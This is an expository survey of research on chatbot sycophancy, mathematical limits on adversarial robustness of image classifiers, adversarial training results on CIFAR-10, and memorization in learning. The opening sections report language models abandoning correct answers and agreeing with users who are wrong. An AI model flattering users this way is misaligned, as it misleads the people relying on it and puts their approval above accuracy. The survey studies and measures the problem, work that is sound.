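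Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. Models that had learned only to predict text shifted toward an answer when the prompt claimed it was correct, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. They mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." After further training, models abandoned correct answers much more often.

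But this change had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. That stage came before any training on human comparisons, so a bias in those comparisons can't explain the change. Training on comparisons then made the problem smaller in one family of models and larger in another.

Researchers could distinguish bad data from non-identifiability by giving the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one that judges quickly and one that checks the facts and judges again a week later. If the careful group no longer preferred flattery, bad data would be a good explanation for much of the problem. Researchers would have evidence for non-identifiability if they found two accounts of raters' values that predict the same choices under every available procedure but recommend different answers from the chatbot.

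I expect the results to depend on the subject. If a user claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, we can check an atlas and see that a rater who prefers agreement has made a mistake. If a user asks whether to apologize to a friend, careful raters may still prefer reassurance. We would then have to decide whether they value reassurance or are giving in to a weakness, and we couldn't settle that by collecting more ratings.

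Non-identifiability only partly explains the failure of the GPT-4o update. More thumbs-up ratings would not have revealed the sycophancy, since a rating does not show whether the user was well served or merely pleased. But OpenAI also had expert testers and written standards, and by its own account its main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, so it had enough information to avoid the failure but gave too much weight to the wrong part of it. Twitter's ranking was closer to the case the theorem describes because it relied almost entirely on user behavior, though the company's commercial interest in attention is at least as good an explanation.

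The theorem also does not make sycophancy inevitable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 percent. Adding a short user profile raised the average rate by seven percentage points, although the profile did not affect whether the user's claim was correct.

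### Assumptions from outside the data

The remedies that companies and researchers have tried all add a normative assumption that could not be learned from clicks and ratings. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they wanted to spend and comparing it with the time they spent. In the example of the two apps, users would say they wanted five videos on one and two on the other, which would resolve the ambiguity. This method assumes that people's survey answers express what they want on reflection.

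Another suggestion is to interrupt a session with a break. If many users leave then, the content was probably tempting them to stay longer than they wanted. But the break might simply have annoyed people who were enjoying themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a designer needs some prior idea of what such a feature does, and that conclusions of this kind "cannot be inferred from data alone."

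Milli and colleagues tried using stated preferences directly, by selecting the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had rated. These selections were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. They contained less hostility toward the reader's own side and about as much toward opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it without increasing people's exposure to their own side. Breaking ties this way required a further judgment about what is good for people to read, which users had not expressed.

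OpenAI relied on written principles. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release. It later committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests look good, in effect deciding that its own standards should sometimes overrule users' preferences.

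Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the chatbot agrees with the user, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above where it was before training. To use their method, someone has to identify the prompts in which the user is wrong. The method also assumes that the original level of sycophancy is acceptable, and the results of Yao and colleagues give some reason to doubt that.

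Written principles can also introduce the sycophancy they are supposed to prevent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. For each of 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, the researchers trained a small model once with instructions that favored the value and once with instructions that favored its opposite. Favoring the value increased inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, by about three percentage points on average. For 20 values picked at random, it increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

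## Proofs that classifiers must be vulnerable to small input changes

Image classifiers have a clear goal, because people rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat, and they often reach it. Yet someone who knows how a classifier works can usually make it give a wrong answer with high confidence by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such a change an **adversarial perturbation**. Since 2018, several theorems have shown that under certain conditions every classifier has this weakness, or at least every classifier that is of reasonable size or is trained on a reasonable amount of data.

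A computer stores an image as a list of d numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each color. In some studies, the attacker may change each number by at most ε. In others, ε limits the Euclidean distance between the old and new lists. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, researchers often allow each number to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every allowed change, so it can't exceed standard accuracy.

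### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which high accuracy rules out robustness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d further features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

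Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51 percent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, so that the weak features have the same distribution as those of the other class. The first feature hardly changes, because 0.06 is small compared with 1.

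Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p).

To see why, let a be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose first feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose first feature is wrong. Then pa + (1 − p)b is at most δ. The attack makes an input whose first feature is right look just like an ordinary input from the other class whose first feature is wrong. An answer that is correct for one is incorrect for the other, so the classifier's accuracy on those attacked inputs is b. By the same reasoning, its accuracy is a on attacked inputs whose first feature is wrong. Robust accuracy is therefore at most pb + (1 − p)a. Multiplying the first inequality by p/(1 − p) shows that this is at most δp/(1 − p), as long as p is at least one half.

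With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the first feature has 95 percent standard accuracy and 95 percent robust accuracy. To reach 99 percent standard accuracy, a classifier must be right on at least 80 percent of the inputs whose first feature is wrong, so it must follow the weak features when they disagree with the first. An attack on the weak features then makes it misclassify inputs whose first feature is right, and its robust accuracy is at most 19 percent. More training data would not help, because the conflict between standard and robust accuracy comes from the distribution itself.

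Photographs would have to resemble this task in two ways. They would need weakly predictive features that an attacker can reverse, and some evidence suggests they have such features. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the digit. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the model, gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the digit fell below a certain level.

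Photographs would also have to lack any reliable feature that survives the attack, which is much less certain. People still recognize the altered images, so they must be using features that survive. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people make more mistakes than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because machines also use brittle features that people ignore. That is possible, but nobody knows the value of p for photographs. If p were 0.999, the theorem would allow 99.9 percent accuracy both with and without an attack.

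### When robustness needs more data

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, there may be too few examples to learn it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for two classes of points scattered around opposite centers, θ and −θ. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each feature is proportional to d^(1/4), where d is the number of features, so any single feature is weak evidence of the class.

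One labeled example is still enough for 99 percent standard accuracy if the noise is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4). The classifier multiplies the example's features by its label and uses the results as weights. For a new point, it computes the weighted sum of the features. The part of this sum due to θ is about d, while the noise mostly cancels out.

The attacker's changes don't cancel out, because moving every feature by ε in the harmful direction lowers the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example the weights are mostly noise, so this sum is roughly d × d^(1/4), and even a small ε can outweigh the signal. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, and the classifier becomes robust once n reaches about ε²√d. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows with the square root of the dimension.

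Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other algorithm can do much better. After seeing few examples, even an ideal learner's estimate of θ has entries smaller than ε. The attacker can therefore subtract this estimate from points of one class and add it to points of the other. Given only those examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. This limit is information-theoretic, so it depends on the number of examples and not on computing power.

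The same paper also describes a task without this problem. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier can round each altered number to the nearer of the two and undo any change smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robustness too. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is close to this case because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. Adding such a rounding step greatly reduced the number of digits networks needed for robust accuracy. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

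The formula applies to two clouds of normally distributed points, not to photographs, so it doesn't give how many images a robust CIFAR-10 classifier would need. But the pattern of errors is consistent with a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks, and it could do so on nearly all its training images but on fewer than half of its test images. On more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy stopped improving with much less training data than robust accuracy did.

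### Why most points can lie near an error

A third group of theorems uses a property of high-dimensional spaces called **concentration of measure**. In some of these spaces, any region that isn't extremely small lies close to almost every point.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied points on two spheres with the same center, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The classifier has to say which sphere a point is on. If it errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

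Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 percent gives a distance of 0.10. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance to 0.21.

The squares of a point's 500 coordinates on the unit sphere add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.04. Almost the whole surface therefore lies near the equator, wherever the pole is placed. An isoperimetric inequality shows that, among regions of a given size, a round cap has the least surface near it, so errors stay farthest from the other points when they form a cap around a pole. But a cap with 1 percent of the surface must reach down to about 0.10 from the equator, where most of the points are.

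Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that made no mistakes on 20 million random points. By searching, they could still find errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. One such classifier for this task compares a point's distance from the center with 1.15, which also makes it robust to any change smaller than 0.15. A network built from squared terms learned a perfect solution when it had unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that comes close to a perfect solution with a modest amount of data.

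Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the assumption that the classifier makes errors. They considered images whose d numbers all lie between 0 and 1, and any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a differently labeled image, with probability at least

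1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

Here U is the highest density of the class, which would be 1 if the images' pixel values were all random and independent. The images with other labels fill at least half the space, and in high dimensions nearly every point lies within ε of a region that large. A class can be safe only if its images are concentrated in the tiny part that remains.

Real image classes may well have a U too large for the guarantee to apply. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate attacks with ε = 10, for which the guarantee disappears once U exceeds about 10^275. A standard color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If no image in a class had any number in the top 1 percent of its range, U would be at least 10^657. Photographs are far more restricted than that, since neighboring pixels are usually similar.

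Shafahi and colleagues also showed that high dimension alone does not make classifiers more vulnerable. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels raises the dimension, but the best possible robustness stays the same relative to the size of the image. They suspect that complex, varied classes make a dataset vulnerable. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

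Experiments on image data give another reason to doubt that concentration explains the failures of real classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of MNIST images and lay an average of 6.59 away from a digit. A network they trained had an error rate of 0.7 percent, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of the digits would therefore permit a much more robust classifier with the same error rate. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated the limits on robustness for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the best robust models fell far short of them in most settings.

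These estimates may be too generous, because they allow errors anywhere. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit must account for the labels. Even so, the known concentration theorems are too weak to explain why classifiers are vulnerable on these two collections.

### Smooth fits and the number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2023), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect robustness with the size of the model. They measure smoothness by the steepest slope L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a model with m parameters fits n training examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

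L ≥ √(nd/m).

A model needs only about n parameters to fit n examples with d-dimensional inputs, but about n × d to fit them with a slope that doesn't grow with n or d.

The proof first considers a single smooth function, chosen before anyone sees the data. In spaces with concentration of measure, its outputs are nearly constant, so it matches n random label errors with probability only about exp(−nd/L²). A model with m parameters can represent roughly exp(m) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to match the errors, m must be at least about nd/L².

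CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so n × d is about 154 million. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem does not specify its constants and images vary in fewer independent ways than they have numbers. The bound applies only to models that fit the noise in the labels. This premise is realistic, since training labels contain errors and large networks often fit them.

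The bound is also only an indirect guide to attacks, because a model can be steep just in places where there are few images, which makes L large although most images are safe. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth fit. The theorem gives a reason to expect small networks to be fragile, but it doesn't rule out robustness in larger ones.

### Can one image classifier be accurate and robust?

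If a classifier gives a different answer somewhere within ε of an image, at least one of the two answers is wrong and the image can't count toward robust accuracy. So a robust classifier must keep its boundaries away from most images. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, extends this reasoning to models that predict numbers or probabilities. Let R be a model's average error, R_ε its average error under attack, and S the average of the squared largest change that an attacker can cause in its prediction. Then

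R + R_ε ≥ S/6,

with squared error for numbers and the usual logarithmic error for probabilities. The reason is that two predictions close to the same correct answer must also be close to each other.

Robustness therefore requires giving up accuracy when every nearly optimal model is steep around typical inputs. This happens in the task by Tsipras and colleagues, where a shift of 0.06 reverses the best prediction, but not in every task. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, calculate how much error on unperturbed inputs a linear model must have to be about as robust as any linear model can be, and in some cases the amount is negligible.

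*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), by Yang and colleagues, offers evidence that a smooth and accurate image classifier exists. They found that in standard datasets, the distance between images of different classes is much larger than the changes made by the usual attacks. If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. It could give each input the label of the nearest possible real image. The altered image would still be within r of the original and more than r from every image of another class, so its label would stay correct.

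The argument requires this gap to exist between all possible images, though, and a collection contains only a sample of them. Samples in high dimensions can look well separated even when the classes overlap. If 60,000 points were drawn from the task by Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features, any two of them would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, far more than the attacker's 0.06. Yet the theorem proves that no classifier for this task is both accurate and robust. People's ability to recognize altered photographs is better evidence that such a classifier exists for images, although an attacker can't search for the most misleading change as easily against a person as against a network.

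If such a classifier exists, something else must explain why adversarial training often lowers standard accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that limited data can be enough to cause this. In linear regression where one model is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, adding altered examples with correct labels can still make predictions worse.

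For example, suppose the correct prediction is 2 times feature A plus 0 times feature B. The features are independent with mean zero, and in ordinary inputs A has a variance of 1 and B a variance of 10. A learner with no information sets both weights to zero, and its average squared error is 4. It is then trained on one altered example with A = 1, B = 1 and the correct answer, 2. The simplest fit gives both features a weight of 1. The weight on A is now closer to its correct value, but the weight on B is further from its own, and because B varies much more, the error rises to 11. One more suitable example would determine both weights and eliminate the error.

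On this account, the remedy is more data, some of which can be unlabeled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into two parts. One measures whether predictions change, which requires no labels, and the other measures whether they are correct. Training on additional unlabeled images improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

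However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. With few MNIST digits, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, but as the training set grew, ordinary training overtook it. They took this as support for a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data themselves. The result would also fit the limited-data explanation if the training sets were still too small for the gap to close, and experiments limited to the available data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

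## Adversarial training measured against the theorems

The theorems about small input changes depend on quantities that nobody has measured for photographs, so they don't settle how robust a real image classifier can become. Adversarial training, the main practical defense, has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to about 75 percent when each pixel value can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust classifiers still make more mistakes on unaltered images than the best ordinary ones.

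### Training on the worst change

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the most harmful allowed version of each image. In symbols, the goal is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where x is an image, y its label, δ a change within the limit, f_θ the network with parameters θ, and L the loss.

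For each training image, the maximization searches for the change within the limit that raises the loss the most. Finding the exact answer would take too long, so the search takes a few small steps that each raise the loss. The minimization then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image. Training repeats both parts with every batch, because a change that misled the earlier network may not mislead the current one.

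Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on a photograph, but only 0.30 after the worst change. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Ordinary training uses the loss on the original photograph, which is 0.05 and leaves little to improve, while adversarial training uses the loss on the changed photograph, which is 1.20.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that a ten-step search for adversarial changes to an image makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. They used TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training that adds the loss on the original image to a penalty for any difference between the predictions for the original and altered images. A larger weight on the penalty favors robustness over standard accuracy, so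 the trade-off in any one model depends partly on the weight its developers chose.

### Why many published defenses failed

Nobody can try every allowed change to an image, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit, since a better attack might find harmful changes that the first one missed. Some defenses look robust only because they make the search fail without removing the harmful changes, for example by making the loss so flat around each image that small steps don't show which direction increases it. A different search method can still find those changes.

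The original tests of defenses could be very misleading. In a late-2020 version of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, four published defenses with standard accuracy between 89 and 94 percent had robust accuracy between 0 and 1.4 percent. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than the original tests had in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

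The leaderboard's documentation (in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* entry) sets three conditions for a defense. Its output must generally respond to small changes in the input, it must not make random choices, and it must not run an optimization while classifying. Defenses that break these rules often only make the attacker's search harder. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) also invite results from attacks designed for a particular defense, in case new defenses become adapted to AutoAttack. Leaderboard figures are still upper limits on robustness, and Talluri cites a newer attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

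### The record on CIFAR-10

Madry and colleagues reached 44 percent robust accuracy in 2018 with the min-max method. Gowal and colleagues reached 66 percent in 2020 with a larger network and more images, and Peng and colleagues reached 71 percent in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues then reached almost 74 percent with a network trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic.

The current leader appears to be MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network after training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) names it the most robust model on the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranks the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, but that model scores 1.6 points lower than MeanSparse.

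| Model | Year | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Bunzel found no models from after 2024 on the leaderboard. Progress may have stopped, or people may just be submitting fewer models.

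### What more computing power and data buy

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, loss, number of search steps and amount of data. They fitted a curve to the best result at each level of compute. Robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01, so ten times the compute would raise it from 60 percent to only 61.4 percent.

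At that rate, going from 60 to 71 percent would take about 20 million times the computing power. The exponent is rounded, so this figure is very rough, but other researchers had already reached 71 percent without nearly that much. The curve describes one set of training methods, which better methods can beat. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that extra computing power helped more when they added a million synthetic images. Their best model reached 60.1 percent. When they tried to reproduce a published result of 63.6 percent, they got 59.9 percent, which suggests that small details of training matter as much as large increases in computing power.

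Bartoldson and colleagues separated the effects of model size and data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using image generators of different quality. For perfect synthetic data, their formula for the loss is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large they get.

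According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computing power, beat it by about one percentage point.

The long-range predictions are less encouraging, because robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent even with unlimited data and computing power. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation the best model used, so the prediction extends the formula far beyond the experiments behind it. It also assumes the same type of network and training method.

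*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The researchers measured how often color shifts, geometric masks, added objects and other alterations made a model misclassify an image. Ten times as much training data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times as many parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually learn from more data. When the researchers separated the two effects, the figure for data fell to 0.5 points and the figure for model size to 12.5.

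The model with the lowest failure rate, 10.3 percent, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as much data did no better, which is a reason to doubt that collecting more images is enough alone. The results provide little evidence about robustness at 8/255, because many of the alterations are plainly visible and none was found by searching for the worst change within a small limit.

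Robustness remains unsolved for language models too. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer reasoning helps against many text attacks but less against stronger ones.

### The loss of standard accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report standard accuracy without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel supplied that comparison for all 186 robust models in four of the leaderboard's tests. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last two columns give the average loss of standard accuracy in percentage points.

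| Test | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per number | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance up to 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 per number | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 per number | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column gives the better estimate of how much robust training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have a different design. The estimate is still imprecise. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published figure for an ordinary network with the same architecture and used a similar network instead. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models were also trained on additional data, which their ordinary counterparts may not have had, so the true drop in accuracy could be larger.

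These averages include many older models. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 average 93.7 percent standard accuracy, about 6 points below the best ordinary model. In the whole comparison, only two robust models beat the ordinary network matched to them, one in the Euclidean test and one on ImageNet, each by about 0.4 points.

Robust training can also make a network worse at handling changes it was not trained on. In an example from the leaderboard's documentation, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 74 percent of images in heavy artificial fog, compared with between 22 and 39 percent for three robust models. However, adversarial training helped on average across all the corruption types in that test.

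### Too little data or too small a network?

The leading robust model has a standard accuracy about 6 points below that of the best ordinary model, and its robust accuracy is 18 points below its own standard accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem suggests that a shortage of data could contribute to both gaps.

The clearest support comes from two networks that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020 with the same architecture. The network trained without additional images had 85.3 percent standard accuracy and 57.1 percent robust accuracy, while the one trained with them had 91.1 and 65.9 percent. Since both figures rose, the first network had not yet reached a point where it could gain robustness only by giving up accuracy.

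The success of synthetic images complicates this explanation. Better use of the same data can't overcome the limit that Schmidt and colleagues proved, but one of the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 71.7 percent using only synthetic images. If the image generator learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, as is common, those photographs already contained much of the information that earlier methods had failed to use. The generator's design may also have added useful assumptions about what images look like. Either way, earlier methods fell short at least partly because they used the data poorly. Researchers would refute the idea that data are still short if they trained on many millions of new, correctly labeled photographs and robust accuracy did not improve.

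Bubeck and Sellke's theorem suggests that networks may be too small. It gives a rough estimate of 154 million parameters needed for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The 79-million-parameter network, about half that size, beat one with 267 million, so reaching the threshold did not determine which model did better. Counting 500 million synthetic images instead would raise the estimate to 1.5 trillion parameters. But the theorem requires a network to fit the errors in its training labels, which is unlikely when training uses most images only once or twice.

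Network size still matters in practice. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it mattered more once they added synthetic data, and under the formula by Bartoldson and colleagues, the network and the data should grow at about the same rate. If much larger networks with plenty of data and training were no more robust, a shortage of capacity could not explain the lack of robustness.

### Images that people also misclassify

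A change of 8/255 can alter what a small photograph shows. Three members of the team behind the scaling formula and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered images that the team's best network got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39 percent of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

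If people would recognize every altered image that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be about 90 percent. This is close to the ceiling that the scaling formula predicts, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as support for both estimates. The agreement could also be a coincidence, given how far the formula extrapolates and how few people took part. The 90 percent figure also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack looked for changes that would mislead the network rather than people.

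Ambiguous images account for at most 28 percent of the network's errors under attack. Removing them raises its robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 percent and the estimate for people to 96.5 percent, which leaves a gap of 17 points on images that people can usually recognize. If a larger group of outsiders recognized nearly all of the 2,629 images, ambiguity would explain very few of the errors.

The invalid images also weaken the argument that a robust and accurate classifier must exist because photographs of different classes lie far apart. If a change within the limit can make people see a picture of a horse as another animal, then the possible images of the two classes are closer together than the samples in the dataset are.

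### How large is the inherent conflict?

In the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, the size of the conflict between standard and robust accuracy depends on p, the reliability of the one feature that survives an attack. The theorem limits robust accuracy to the standard error rate multiplied by p/(1 − p), so results on CIFAR-10 can only rule out low values of p. For the 2018 model by Madry and colleagues, p would have to be at least 0.77. For the leading model, which has an error rate of 6.4 percent and a robust accuracy of 75.3 percent, p would have to be at least 0.92.

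Even a value of 0.92 doesn't account for the results. The reliable feature alone would then give 92 percent accuracy under attack, but the leading model reaches only 75 percent. The ordinary model in the first table has a standard accuracy of 94.78 percent, so the theorem would allow it a robust accuracy of up to 61 percent, but its robust accuracy is zero. An inherent conflict might explain why robust models haven't matched the 99.5 percent standard accuracy of the best ordinary ones, but not why they fail so often under attack or why ordinary training gives no robustness at all.

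A single classifier that matched the best ordinary models on unaltered photographs, and matched people on altered ones, would refute the claim that standard accuracy and robustness conflict on CIFAR-10. An easier experiment would at least measure the conflict better. Bunzel notes that nobody has published the standard accuracy of an ordinary network with the leading model's architecture, and suggests training one. If that network, trained on the same images, also reached about 94 percent, robustness would have reduced standard accuracy very little at this level. If it reached 99 percent, the loss would be real, though a shortage of data could still be the cause.

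## Why learning from rare cases requires memorizing them

Image classifiers typically reach 95 to 100 percent accuracy on their training images, even when they classify only 50 to 80 percent of new images correctly. When researchers gave the images in ImageNet random labels, leaving no pattern to learn, classifiers trained with standard methods still learned more than 90 percent of the labels.

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that for some kinds of data the most accurate learner has to memorize. Textbooks, by contrast, usually present memorization as the opposite of learning, because a model that stores its examples hasn't found the pattern behind them. The result matters for privacy, because people want accurate models that don't store details about individuals.

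### Many rare kinds of example

Photographs labeled "bird" show different species, from different angles, against different backgrounds. The photographs that share a combination of these form a subpopulation, a group of similar examples with the same label. In many collections, a few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, which gives the data a long tail.

The standard example is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations, the rarest 45,000 make up about 20 percent of the data. In a training set of 50,000 examples drawn from this distribution, about 8,500 (17 percent) are each the only example from their subpopulation. About 17 percent of new examples come from subpopulations that are absent from the training set.

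Feldman defines **label memorization** by comparing two versions of the same training process:

memorization of an example = P(correct on it, trained with it) − P(correct on it, trained without it).

The probabilities are over the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting parameters. Suppose a network correctly classifies an odd photograph of a bobsled in 98 percent of training runs that include it and 10 percent of runs that don't. The memorization score is the difference, 0.88. For a typical photograph of one, the percentages might be 99 and 97, for a score of 0.02.

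Averaged over the training set, the score is roughly the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. A network with 100 percent training accuracy and 76 percent test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24. Finding memorized examples in such a network isn't evidence that memorizing them helped. It also isn't evidence of overfitting, where accuracy on new data gets worse as training continues. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) report in *SoK*, a review of memorization research, that memorization usually starts before overfitting.

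### The cost of leaving rare examples unlearned

Feldman's model draws the frequency of each subpopulation at random from a list, called the prior, and rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. The labels are independent of the frequencies. In the simplest version, all members of a subpopulation are identical, so a learner that gets a training example wrong also gets the rest of that example's subpopulation wrong.

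A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). To find the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen once, we average α over the prior, giving each value a weight proportional to this probability:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Each single example that the learner gets wrong therefore adds τ to its expected error on new data. The best possible learner gets every training example right and makes its best guess about subpopulations it has never seen. So for any learner,

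expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of single examples it gets wrong).

With the Zipf prior, 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, τ is about 0.47/50,000. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a learner guesses at random on the 8,500 single examples. It gets about 7,650 of them wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 7,650 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error is about 15 percent, so the learner's error is about 22 percent.

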